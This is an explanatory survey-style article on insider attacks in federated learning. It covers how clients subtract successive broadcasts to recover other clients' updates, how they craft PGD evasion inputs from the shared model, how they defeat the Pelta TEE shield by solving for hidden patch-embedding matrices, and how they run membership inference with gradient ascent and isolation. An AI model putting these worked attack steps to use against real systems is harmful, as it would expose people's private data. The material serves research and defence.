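# Insider Attacks Through Model Updates and Shared Models in Federated Learning

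## How a federated round works and what each party can read

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each party, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data, which stays on its machine, and sends a *server* only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the method and its name, primarily for use on phones. A keyboard app could learn a great deal from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to collect it in one place.

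The data stay on the clients, but clients and server exchange two kinds of message that both depend on the data. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this at the outset. They noted that a client's message can never contain more information about its records than the records themselves do, and they expected it usually to contain much less. But they also described, in a footnote, a case where the message exposes private text. If a model's input is a list of the words in a text, and a client sends the total gradient over its data (the slope of the model's error with respect to each parameter), the non-zero entries show exactly which words the person typed.

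An *insider* is an attacker who exploits these messages from a legitimate role in the system. Insiders receive the messages during normal training, whereas outsiders must first tap a line or break into a machine. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) judge insiders more harmful because outsiders can usually only infer things about the data or the model, while insiders can also change how the model behaves.

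### The round, step by step

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands. In the template from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the server first picks the clients for the round. Phones typically offer themselves only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends each chosen client a message, called the *broadcast*, containing the current parameters and a program for training them.

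Each client now runs the program on its own records. It usually splits the records into small batches, computes the gradient of the error on one batch, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass over its data several times. The client's *update* is its final parameters minus its starting parameters, and the *upload* is the message that carries the update back.

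Once enough uploads have arrived, the server may ignore any that come late. It computes a weighted average of the updates, the *aggregate*, and adds it to the old parameters to get the new *global model*. The server sends out this model in the next broadcast.

McMahan and colleagues named their version of this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Their clients return whole models and the server averages those. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the rule in terms of the changes, which is more convenient for following what an attacker can work out. With the original weighting by amount of data, it reads:

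w(t+1) = w(t) + η Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k

Here w(t) is the full list of parameters broadcast in round t, and w(t+1) is the list after that round. The sum Σ runs over the clients k whose uploads the server uses in the round. Client k trains on n_k records, and n is the total number of records across these clients, so the weights n_k/n add up to 1. The update Δ_k equals w_k − w(t), where w_k is client k's parameters after local training. The server's learning rate, η, scales the whole step. With η = 1, the old parameters cancel out, and the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models, as in the original FedAvg.

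A client hides nothing from the server by uploading its whole model instead of the difference, because the server sent w(t) to the client and can subtract it.

The amount of local training affects what an upload contains. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, a client that makes E passes over its n_k records in batches of size B takes E × n_k/B steps. For example, 20 passes over 600 records in batches of 50 take 240 steps, so the update combines 240 gradients, each computed at slightly different parameters. If the client instead takes a single step over all its data, its update is the gradient multiplied by a constant, so anyone who reads the upload can also read the gradient.

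### A few organisations, or millions of phones

Federated learning covers two kinds of system. In one, organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together. Avent and colleagues call this *cross-silo* and give 2 to 100 clients as typical. The clients are nearly always online, the system can address each by name, and most take part in every round. In the other, *cross-device*, the clients are phones or similar devices. The population ranges from a million to ten billion devices, of which the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least one device in twenty can be expected to drop out of a given round, and a given phone will probably take part only once.

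How much an insider can see and influence depends on how many clients take part and how often each is selected. One hospital in a consortium of ten sees every broadcast and, if the members hold similar amounts of data, supplies a tenth of every aggregate. A phone may see only one broadcast and contribute one part in hundreds or thousands to that round's aggregate. Avent and colleagues remark that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have enormous impact among organisations.

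Both kinds are in use. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model that Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings built with federated learning, and credits it with an 80 percent success rate and with keeping NT$360 million out of criminal hands. It also says that federated learning "localizes, aggregates, and anonymizes data", but "anonymizes" is too strong for the basic method. Avent and colleagues state that the baseline has no formal privacy guarantee, and the message in the 2016 footnote's keyboard example is far from anonymous.

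The best-known use with phones is Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) counts more than thirty Gboard language models that Google trained and launched this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now has a successor in production, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients and hardware-protected servers process it. The round described above is therefore the older design for Gboard.

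### What each position can read and alter

The table sets out the positions in the basic system, before any special protection.

| Position | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The broadcast of every round it joins; its own data and update | Its data, its local training, its upload |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every upload, with its sender; every global model | Nothing, since it follows the protocol |
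| Malicious server | The same | The broadcasts, the choice of clients, the aggregation |
| Peer, in a system with no server | The models its neighbours send | The model it sends to them |
| Outside eavesdropper | Both kinds of message, if they travel unencrypted | Nothing, as long as it only listens |

An *honest-but-curious* insider follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives, while a *malicious* insider departs from the protocol. Daly and colleagues (2024) interpret the first kind as an attacker inside the service provider who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but can store what the server receives and analyse it later. Clients can also be honest-but-curious or malicious.

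Besides the uploads, the server knows which clients take part in each round, what categories of data each client holds and, in some systems, the size of each dataset, according to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020) point out in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* that a malicious server can decide who takes part and send a specially prepared model to one client. It can also invent clients. If most of the participants in a round are fakes whose updates the server already knows, the aggregate does little to hide the updates from the few real ones.

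A malicious client controls less, but more than its small share of the data suggests. It does not have to run the training program it received, so its upload can contain any numbers. Under the basic rule, it can also influence its own weight, because the server cannot see the data and must rely on the n_k that the client reports.

Some systems have no server, and the clients act as peers. Each peer sends its model to a few neighbours in a network, receives theirs, and averages the models. There is no single global model, although the local models should converge over time. Like a client in a system with a server, a peer controls the messages it sends. But what it reads is closer to what a server reads, because it receives each neighbour's parameters individually, before they are averaged with anyone else's.

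An outsider who listens to unencrypted traffic can read the same messages as the sender and receiver. One who poses as the server to a client, and as the client to the server, can also change the messages, and Enthoven and Al-Ars treat this man-in-the-middle attacker as equivalent to a malicious server. Ordinary transport encryption, as used in online banking, stops eavesdropping, and with proper identity checks it also stops impersonation. Enthoven and Al-Ars assume these protections are always in place, so they count only clients and servers as attackers.

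Encrypting messages in transit does not stop the server or the clients from reading what they receive, because the recipient holds the key. A client has to decrypt the broadcast model to train on it, and the server in the basic design has to decrypt the uploads before it can add them up. Encryption also does not prevent a participant from tampering with its own update. It can establish that an upload came from a certain hospital and that nobody changed it in transit, but a falsified update from that hospital meets both conditions.

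### White-box access

An attacker has *white-box access* to a model when they know its architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and the values of its parameters. With *black-box access*, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like a customer of an online service. The practical difference is that a white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives exactly how the model's error would change with a small change to any input or parameter. They can do this on their own machine as often as they like, with nobody counting the queries.

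Operators of ordinary models often keep the parameters secret, but federated learning broadcasts them to clients as part of normal operation. Avent and colleagues noted that, as a result, "the model may be accessible to any malicious client", which increases the need for defences against stronger attackers who have this access. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) reviewed the published attacks in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*. They found that most were white-box and attributed this to the nature of federated learning.

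A phone that takes part only once gets the model as it stood in that round, and training then continues without it. Avent and colleagues call this *stale* white-box access, and they attribute full white-box access only to organisations that join every round and attackers who control a large pool of devices. How much staleness hampers an attacker depends on the attack, but it matters less late in training, when the parameters have nearly settled. The phone may also receive the finished model along with everyone else, and an attacker who has fully compromised the phone has white-box access to whatever model the app contains.

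Designers could also hide the model from the clients. Avent and colleagues discuss training inside protected hardware on the client's device, and training on parameters that stay encrypted throughout, using schemes that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. When they wrote, many phones lacked suitable hardware, and the encrypted arithmetic needed a great deal of computation for even one round of training a deep network. In an ordinary design, then, clients can read the model they receive, and an operator who wants to prevent this has to build extra protection.

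### Subtracting one broadcast from the next

A client that receives two successive broadcasts can learn something about the other clients with no more than school arithmetic. Suppose three clients hold equal amounts of data, the server uses η = 1, and the model has a single parameter. It stands at 1.00 in one broadcast and at 1.20 in the next. The attacker, one of the three, knows that its own update was +0.30. The parameter moved by the average of the three updates, so the three together come to 3 × 0.20, and the attacker takes its own away:

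3 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.30

The other two updates sum to 0.30. The third client cannot tell from the subtraction whether they are, for example, 0.15 each or 0.50 and −0.20, and this ambiguity is the only protection the two honest clients have against it.

With only two clients, an attacker can calculate the other client's update exactly. If the parameter again moves by +0.20 and the attacker's update is again +0.30, the other client's update is 2 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10. The server would read the same value in that client's upload, but the attacker gets it without access to the upload. If there are three clients, two dishonest ones can pool their updates to calculate the third's in the same way.

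A real model has thousands or millions of parameters, and the subtraction works on each one separately, so the attacker obtains a complete list of changes. For unequal datasets the rule needs only its weights put back. If a marks the attacker, the others' updates, each multiplied by its record count, add up to

(n/η) × (w(t+1) − w(t)) − n_a Δ_a

The attacker therefore needs both broadcasts, the learning rate, the total number of records and its own contribution. Members of a small consortium may well have all of these, because they agreed on the settings and receive every broadcast. A phone rarely will. If it joins in round 40 and again in round 900, the difference between the two broadcasts it receives combines the aggregates of 860 rounds, each with dozens to thousands of participants. The server's calculation can also be an obstacle, because some of the rules that Reddi and colleagues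 propose carry over a running average from earlier rounds, which an attacker would have to separate out before subtracting anything.

### Three protections and whom they restrain

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol in which clients add masks to their updates that cancel in the sum, so the server learns the aggregate but no individual update. It is designed to protect clients from the server, and the usual guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server.

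*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one client's entire dataset, can change the probabilities of training outcomes. Systems achieve it by clipping the updates and adding random noise. It limits what the inclusion of that data can reveal to anyone who sees the outcome, including the clients that receive the broadcasts and the eventual users of the model.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running inside it. Most proposals use a TEE on the server to restrain the server's operator, but a TEE on a client's device could restrain the client.

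Each protection is aimed at a particular party, so the others may still learn as much as before. The subtraction in the three-client example works just as well under secure aggregation, since the attacker uses only the global model, which the protocol reveals by design. Differential privacy makes the subtraction less effective, but if the server adds the noise, the clients have to trust it to do so. The Gboard models that Daly and colleagues (2024) describe used this arrangement, with values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69. Apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 for the strictest of these models and nearly 900,000 for the loosest, for which the formal limit guarantees very little.

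Protecting clients from the server can also make it easier for a malicious client to attack. A server that sees each update can discard those that seem wrong. Under secure aggregation it sees only the sum, and Avent and colleagues note that this makes most defences against manipulated updates harder to apply.

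## A client uses the shared model to build inputs that fool other clients

A client can train honestly, upload an honest update and still attack the other clients. It keeps a copy of the broadcast model and searches on its own machine for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. It then presents the altered input to another client, which makes the same mistake if it runs the same model.

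Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an *internal evasion attack*. Their example is a spam filter that many mail users train together. A spammer joins as a client, adjusts a message until the filter on his own device lets it through, and sends it to everyone else. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, imagine a client that designs stickers to make vehicles running the shared model misread road signs.

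The attacker needs only the model that the server broadcasts, so protections for uploaded updates do not help. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the attacker computes its update as the protocol requires. Differential privacy adds noise to the model, but the attacker and victim receive the same noisy model. The attacker does all the computation offline, often after training has finished, so the server cannot detect it.

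### Moving the input instead of the parameters

Training moves the parameters to lower the error. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the error changes with each input value, and moves the input to raise it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard method and the one Kim and colleagues use, repeats this step:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) )

Here x(t) is the input after t steps, y is its correct label, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each input value, and the attacker uses only the signs of the entries, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. If the result is too far from the original input, the projection Π moves it back within a set limit, which keeps the change small enough for people to overlook. The limit may apply to each value separately (no pixel may change by more than ε) or to the overall length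 of the change.

A spam filter might compute the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ from three features of a message and mark the message as spam if the score is above zero. A spam message with features (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.5. To raise the error, the attacker has to lower the score by reducing x₁ and x₃ and increasing x₂. With α = 0.05, the first step gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.05) and a score of 0.2. The second gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.00) and a score of −0.1, so the filter lets the message through.

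No feature has changed by more than 0.1. If the limit had been 0.08, the projection would have pulled the second step back to (0.42, 0.28, 0.02), which scores 0.02 and still counts as spam. For a linear model, the largest possible drop is the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.08 × 6 = 0.48. Each extra feature adds a term to that sum, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a deep network, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker recomputes it at every step.

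### How well the attack carries over to other clients

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CelebA (celebrity faces) and a collection of true and fake news articles. They split the data unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack every other one. Each attack used ten PGD steps and limited the length of the change to 4.5.

The experiments compared three ways of training. Under FedAvg, all clients end up with one model. Under local training, each client learns only from its own data. Under FedEM, a form of *personalised* federated learning, the clients jointly train a few component models (three here), and each client mixes them in proportions that suit its own data.

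They also ran each method with *adversarial training*, in which clients alter some of their own training examples with PGD and teach the model to classify them correctly anyway. For comparison, an outsider built altered inputs on a separate model, which it trained with FedAvg from a different random seed. On CIFAR-10, the victims classified these percentages of inputs correctly:

| Training method | Unaltered inputs | Altered by an insider | Altered by the outsider |
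|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Local | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Personalised (FedEM) | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Local with adversarial training | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Personalised with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66 | 48 | 62 |

Without a defence, the insider's advantage on CIFAR-10 is negligible, because the outsider's substitute model works almost as well. The advantage is larger on the other datasets. Under FedAvg, victims correctly classified 13 percent of the outsider's inputs on CelebA and 25 percent on the news articles, but none of the insider's. The advantage grows when the clients use adversarial training. The hardened FedAvg model correctly classifies most of the outsider's inputs, but the insider has a copy of that model and can use its gradient to find the remaining weaknesses. On the news articles, adversarial training raised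 accuracy against the outsider to 61 percent but left it at zero against the insider.

Clients that train locally face the opposite trade-off, since the attack does them little harm but their models are so poor that few people would want them. The comparison also somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the altered images come from the attacker's own data, and a victim that learned from a different mix of images would misclassify some of them even unaltered.

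Sharing parameters makes clients' models more accurate but also more alike. Kim and colleagues compared two models by measuring how far an input could move in a given direction before each model's answer changed, then taking the difference between the two distances. In the directions that attacks follow, the average difference on CIFAR-10 was zero for FedAvg, 4.5 for FedEM and 24 for local training. Attacks transferred less well between models that differed more.

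pFedDef, which combines personalisation with adversarial training, raised this difference to 32.7. In the directions that lead to ordinary images of another class, the difference stayed at 8.8, close to FedEM's 6.8. The models therefore differ mainly in the directions an attacker would use.

pFedDef withstood 48 percent of the insider's inputs, compared with 30 percent for FedAvg with adversarial training, a relative improvement of 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, it lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. On CelebA, both methods reached 78 percent accuracy on unaltered images, and pFedDef withstood 35 percent of the insider's inputs, compared with 18 percent for FedAvg with adversarial training.

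A simpler kind of personalisation may work nearly as well as pFedDef. When clients trained the finished FedAvg model further on their own data, their models became less alike and harder to attack. With adversarial training, they were about as robust as pFedDef's models. Too much extra training made the models overfit, which reduced their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Personalisation in FedEM hides only the proportions in which a victim mixes the component models, because every client receives all the components. Kim and colleagues tested up to three colluding clients, each from a different part of the data, who averaged their alterations to the inputs. Collusion made attacks on plain FedEM more successful, but pFedDef remained resistant. An attacker with all the components could also search for a single alteration that works across many mixtures, which would be a harder test than averaging.

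The evidence is also stronger for pictures than for text. In the news experiment, the classifier's input was a list of numbers that a language model had computed from each article. An attacker who can alter those numbers directly has an easier job than a spammer, who must find words that produce the altered numbers.

### Newer results on transfer and adversarial training

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied the case where attacker and victim both continue training the broadcast model on their own data. They used FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the broadcast parameters, and the attacker could be a current or former client. Undefended victims classified fewer than 1 percent of the altered images correctly, though each pixel value could change by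 at most 8/255. This held with 10 or 100 clients, for two network designs and four attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and when the clients had very different data.

Their theory explains why transfer should weaken as models diverge. If the error changes by at most ι for each unit of distance between two sets of parameters, then the same altered input x′ satisfies

|L(w_A, x′) − L(w_V, x′)| ≤ ι ‖w_A − w_V‖

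where w_A and w_V are the attacker's and the victim's parameters. Xiong and colleagues then bound the distance between the parameters by the difference between the two clients' mixes of classes. Their printed formula adds up signed differences between class shares, which always cancel to zero, but the experiments use absolute differences. There, the correlation between the difference in class mix and the gap in error was moderate, above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Together with the near-total failure of the undefended victims, this suggests that clients should not rely on having unusual data for protection.

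Adversarial training did much better here than in the earlier experiments, letting victims correctly classify 78 to 84 percent of altered images when the CIFAR-10 data was evenly distributed. Kim and colleagues' figure of 30 percent may be lower largely because they allowed the attacker to make larger changes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with a length of about 1.7, compared with the 4.5 they allowed, if both papers scale the pixels the same way.

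When the data were uneven, the figure fell to between 45 and 49 percent, and on SVHN to between 23 and 33 percent. Kim and colleagues instead found that FedAvg with adversarial training resisted insiders less well as the clients' data became more alike, so it is unclear how uneven data affects this defence. Xiong and colleagues also add a filter that splits each image into components and learns to weaken those an attacker exploits. It gained roughly 1 to 9 points over adversarial training alone.

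Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every client has to attack its own examples repeatedly while it trains. Kim and colleagues let well-equipped clients alter more of their data to make up for weaker ones, and found little further benefit beyond altering 30 percent of the data or taking five PGD steps. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still recommends their personalised version as the remedy for evasion. This defence may also help an attacker, because every client in such a federation holds a robust model, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models are better tools for attacking other models.

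### Pelta: hiding the first layers from the client

Pelta, a defence by Queyrut and colleagues, tries to hide the gradient from the attacker by putting the first layers of the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the client's device. The other layers stay in ordinary memory. Queyrut and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious attacker who can read everything outside the TEE and run the model on any input.

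If u is the output of the hidden layers, the chain rule splits the gradient that PGD needs into two factors:

∂L/∂x = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂u

The attacker can still compute ∂L/∂u, the effect of u on the error, because all the layers after u are visible. It can no longer compute ∂u/∂x, the effect of each pixel on u. Queyrut and colleagues hide the first layers because hiding a middle layer would achieve nothing. The device has to compute correct gradients all the way back for training, so the attacker could read them again on the input side of the hidden layer.

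The design also suits small enclaves. TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and similar devices, may offer only 30 MB of memory, while large transformer models can exceed 500 MB. Queyrut and colleagues estimate that the shield covers 1.34 percent of the largest transformer they tested and needs about 15 MB. They simulated the shield by withholding the hidden values from the attacker and did not measure its speed on a device.

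They tested three Vision Transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and Big Transfer (BiT). The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each test they picked 1,000 images that the model classified correctly, so a model would score 100 percent if every attack failed.

Five of their six attacks target single models:

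- FGSM takes one large step along the sign of the gradient.
- PGD takes 20 small ones.
- MIM carries over some of the direction from earlier steps.
- APGD adapts its step size as it goes.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for a wrong answer and a small change at once, by minimising a sum of two terms.

The sixth, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), targets a pair of models by blending their gradients.

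Under the shield, the attacker replaced the missing factor with *upsampling*, using a randomly chosen filter to stretch ∂L/∂u to the size of the image. The table gives the percentage accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images without and with the shield.

| Attack | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.2 → 99.3 | 23.9 → 75.6 | 84.8 → 90.9 |
| PGD | 1.2 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 81.3 | 0.0 → 74.1 |
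| MIM | 6.2 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 95.9 | 0.0 → 83.1 |
| C&W | 0.0 → 99.1 | 0.0 → 95.2 | 0.0 → 98.0 |
| APGD | 0.0 → 90.6 | 0.0 → 57.1 | 0.0 → 57.3 |

For the sixth attack, SAGA, the defender paired a ViT with a BiT and chose one at random for each image. Under this attack, the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.2 percent without the shield and 98.8 percent with both models shielded. When only the ViT was shielded, the BiT's accuracy was 0.3 percent, because the attack then concentrated on the model whose gradient was still exposed.

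The shield does not change the model's answers, so it does not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Queyrut and colleagues report this accuracy, for instance 99.4 percent for ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10, although the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) faults Pelta for not reporting it.

### Ways around the shield

The high scores were measured against an attacker who guesses the missing factor at random. Even so, APGD fooled the shielded ResNet-56 on 43 percent of the images. Queyrut and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional layers, whose output keeps the spatial layout of the image, so a stretched gradient still points in roughly the right direction. They suggest hiding more layers in such models.

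A better-prepared attacker would build an imitation of the hidden layers. It would run the real model forwards, including the part inside the TEE, and compute the gradient backwards through the imitation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this technique in 2018 as *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*, to show that defending a model by obscuring its gradients is fragile. Queyrut and colleagues argue that it should be hard here because the attacker has little time before the next broadcast makes the model obsolete, and knows nothing about the hidden parameters.

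Both reasons are weak. Pelta is also supposed to protect the finished model after training, when there are no more broadcasts. Many image models also start from published parameters, which an attacker can download and use as a first guess at the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues left this case to future work, noting that the defender could avoid it by training its own first layers.

For the Vision Transformers, an attacker may not need to guess. The hidden part cuts the image into patches, multiplies the pixel values of each patch by one matrix, and adds a fixed vector for the patch's position. The result has to leave the TEE because the layers outside take it as input, so whoever controls the device can read it. The attacker can feed in an image of zeros to get the fixed vectors, then subtract them from the result for any other image. The difference is the pixel values times the matrix,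 which gives linear equations for the matrix.

A 16-by-16 colour patch has 768 values, and a 224-by-224 image has 196 patches, so four varied images and the blank one give enough equations to solve for the whole matrix, which supplies the missing term ∂u/∂x. Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two sets of learned values at once keeps the attacker from recovering them with certainty, but the attacker does not need to recover the position vectors separately. The hidden convolution in the BiT models is also linear in the pixels, so the same approach should work there. Queyrut and colleagues tested only the random upsampling, not this approach or a trained imitation.

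The attacker can train a surrogate for the whole model instead of recovering the hidden layers exactly. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) developed this attack against models that sit partly in a TEE, and *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare such schemes. The attacker takes a public model of the same design, copies in all of the victim model's exposed layers, and trains the result on the victim's answers to queries. The number of queries is at most 1 percent of the size of the training set. For the largest transformer in the Pelta tests, the surrogate would start with more than 98 percent of the victim's parameters.

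Sun and colleagues conclude that shielding only the layers nearest the input, or only those nearest the output, cannot fully stop the attack. They measured how well the surrogate performs and what it reveals about the training data, but did not test evasion. They do note that a thief could use the surrogate to mislead a self-driving car's vision system. More elaborate schemes have also failed. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, which disguises a language model's weights before sending them to a fast but untrusted processor. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks schemes that mask the data passing between trusted hardware and such a processor. Neither paper concerns evasion, but both are evidence against assuming that a partly hidden model leaks nothing through its exposed part.

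Hiding the whole model would close these routes. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) compresses an entire vision transformer to fit into TrustZone. On CIFAR-10, a small model shrank from 83 MB to 3.5 MB, its accuracy fell from 97.3 to 96.5 percent, and it took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 1.02 on the device's graphics processor. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, by 3 to 4 points. In a comparison of attacks on a larger transformer, altered inputs succeeded 99.4 percent of the time with white-box access and still succeeded 60 percent of the time with black-box access, where the attacker sees none of the parameters.

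An attacker can also estimate the gradient from queries alone. In the three-feature spam filter, adding 0.01 to x₁ raises the score by 0.02, so the attacker can infer that the weight is 2. The same method works on a deep network if the attacker can see its scores, but it takes one query per input value, or 3,072 for each step on a CIFAR-10 image. At the speed Wilson and colleagues measured, ten steps would take about nine hours, though more efficient methods need fewer queries. A company that offers a model online can charge for queries or cut off a suspicious customer, but a federated client queries the copy on its own device, where only the TEE could impose a limit. Queyrut and colleagues state that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks.

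TEE-X also covers only the use of a finished model. A federated client has to train the model too, which takes more memory and computation. If it trains the model outside the TEE, it can read all the parameters.

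## Inferring who was in the training data from repeated updates

An insider who saves the messages from many rounds can use them to investigate the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether a client trained on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If several clinics train a model only on people with HIV, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

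In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) developed attacks that the server or a client could carry out. They tested them on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Texas100 (hospital discharge records) and Purchase100 (shopping histories).

### Why a training record has a smaller gradient

As training fits the model to a record, the gradient of the error on that record shrinks towards zero because little is left to correct. For a record outside the training data, the gradient shrinks only as far as the model learns general patterns that also apply to that record. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training records, so they can also memorise individual records. On Purchase100, the gradients of members (records in the training data) shrank during training, while those of non-members did not.

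This makes the gradient a better indicator of membership than the model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues attacked a fully trained DenseNet, an image classifier with 82 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Using only its outputs, they distinguished members from non-members with 67.7 percent accuracy according to their results table, though their introduction gives 54.5 percent. With gradients, they reached 74.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, because they tested equal numbers of each.

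A ResNet with a similar gap between training and test accuracy leaked less, at 64.3 percent. The ResNet had 1.7 million parameters and the DenseNet had 25.6 million, so Nasr and colleagues suspect that the DenseNet's larger capacity helped it memorise.

### What the attack model takes as input

The attacker runs the candidate record through every saved copy of the model. For each copy, it computes the model's output, the hidden-layer values, the error, and the gradient of the error with respect to each layer's parameters. It feeds all of these, with the record's correct label, into a second neural network, the *attack model*, which returns one score for how likely the record is to have been in the training data.

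The attack model processes all the copies together, so it can use changes over time. An error that falls from 2.1 to 0.2 over several rounds is stronger evidence of membership than one that falls from 2.1 to 1.6. The server can save each client's uploads and attack that client individually. A client can save only the broadcasts, so it can learn that another client holds the record, but not which one.

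Clients usually train on the same records in every round, which strengthens the trace those records leave in the model. In an experiment with AlexNet, an older image classifier, clients uploaded updates after every epoch, or pass over their data. The server's accuracy at inferring whether a record was in the training data was 57.4 percent with five copies of the model from epochs 5 to 25, and 85.1 percent with five copies from epochs 100 to 300. This comparison shows the value of later rounds, not of more rounds.

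The evidence that several rounds beat one is less direct. The 85.1 percent compares with 75.1 percent for an attack on a single, centrally trained AlexNet, but that model had more training data. On Texas100 and Purchase100, the server scored one or two points lower than an attacker with one centrally trained model. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes each client's influence on the model.

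They also gave the attacker extensive prior knowledge. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, each client trained on 30,000 images, and the attacker trained its attack model on 15,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members. A real server would rarely know half of a client's dataset. Nasr and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no membership labels, only a collection of records that overlaps with the training data. It sorts the records into two groups and labels the group with smaller gradients as members. On the centrally trained DenseNet, it reached 71.2 percent accuracy.

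For large language models, one round may be enough. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning starts from a trained model and can nearly converge in one pass, so there is little history to exploit. Their honest-but-curious server uses a property of linear layers instead. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the gradient for W over a batch is

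∂L/∂W = Σ gᵢ hᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for record i and gᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output. Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs hᵢ. The server computes h for its candidate record and checks whether it can rebuild h from the rows. If almost nothing is left over, it concludes that the record was in the batch. Deng and colleagues report nearly 100 percent accuracy in most tests on four language models, with clients that upload the gradient of a single batch.

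### Raising the error to see whether training lowers it

An active attacker does not wait for the trace to form. It moves the parameters in the direction that increases the error on the target record x, a step called *gradient ascent*:

W ← W + γ ∂Lₓ/∂W

Here W is the set of all the model's parameters, Lₓ is the error on x, and γ sets the step size. A malicious server broadcasts the altered parameters directly. A malicious client uploads them, so averaging weakens the change before it reaches the other clients. If a client holds x, its honest training quickly reduces the raised error on x; otherwise the error stays high and rises further when the attacker repeats the step.

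Suppose the error on x is (w − 2)² for a single parameter w, and no other record's error depends on w. At w = 1.8 the error is 0.04 and the gradient is −0.4. With γ = 0.5, the attacker moves w to 1.6, which raises the error to 0.16. A client that holds x and trains with a learning rate of 0.25 moves w back to 1.8. If no client holds x, w stays at 1.6, and the attacker's next step moves w to 1.2 and raises the error to 0.64.

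A server can also isolate its target by withholding the other clients' contributions. The target then keeps training its own model, and its records leave a stronger trace there. The table shows the attack accuracy in percent with four clients.

| Attacker | CIFAR-100 (DenseNet) | Texas100 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, passive | 72.2 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Client, gradient ascent | 76.7 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
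| Server, passive | 79.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| Server, gradient ascent | 82.1 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Server, isolation | 84.3 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| Server, isolation and gradient ascent | 87.3 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

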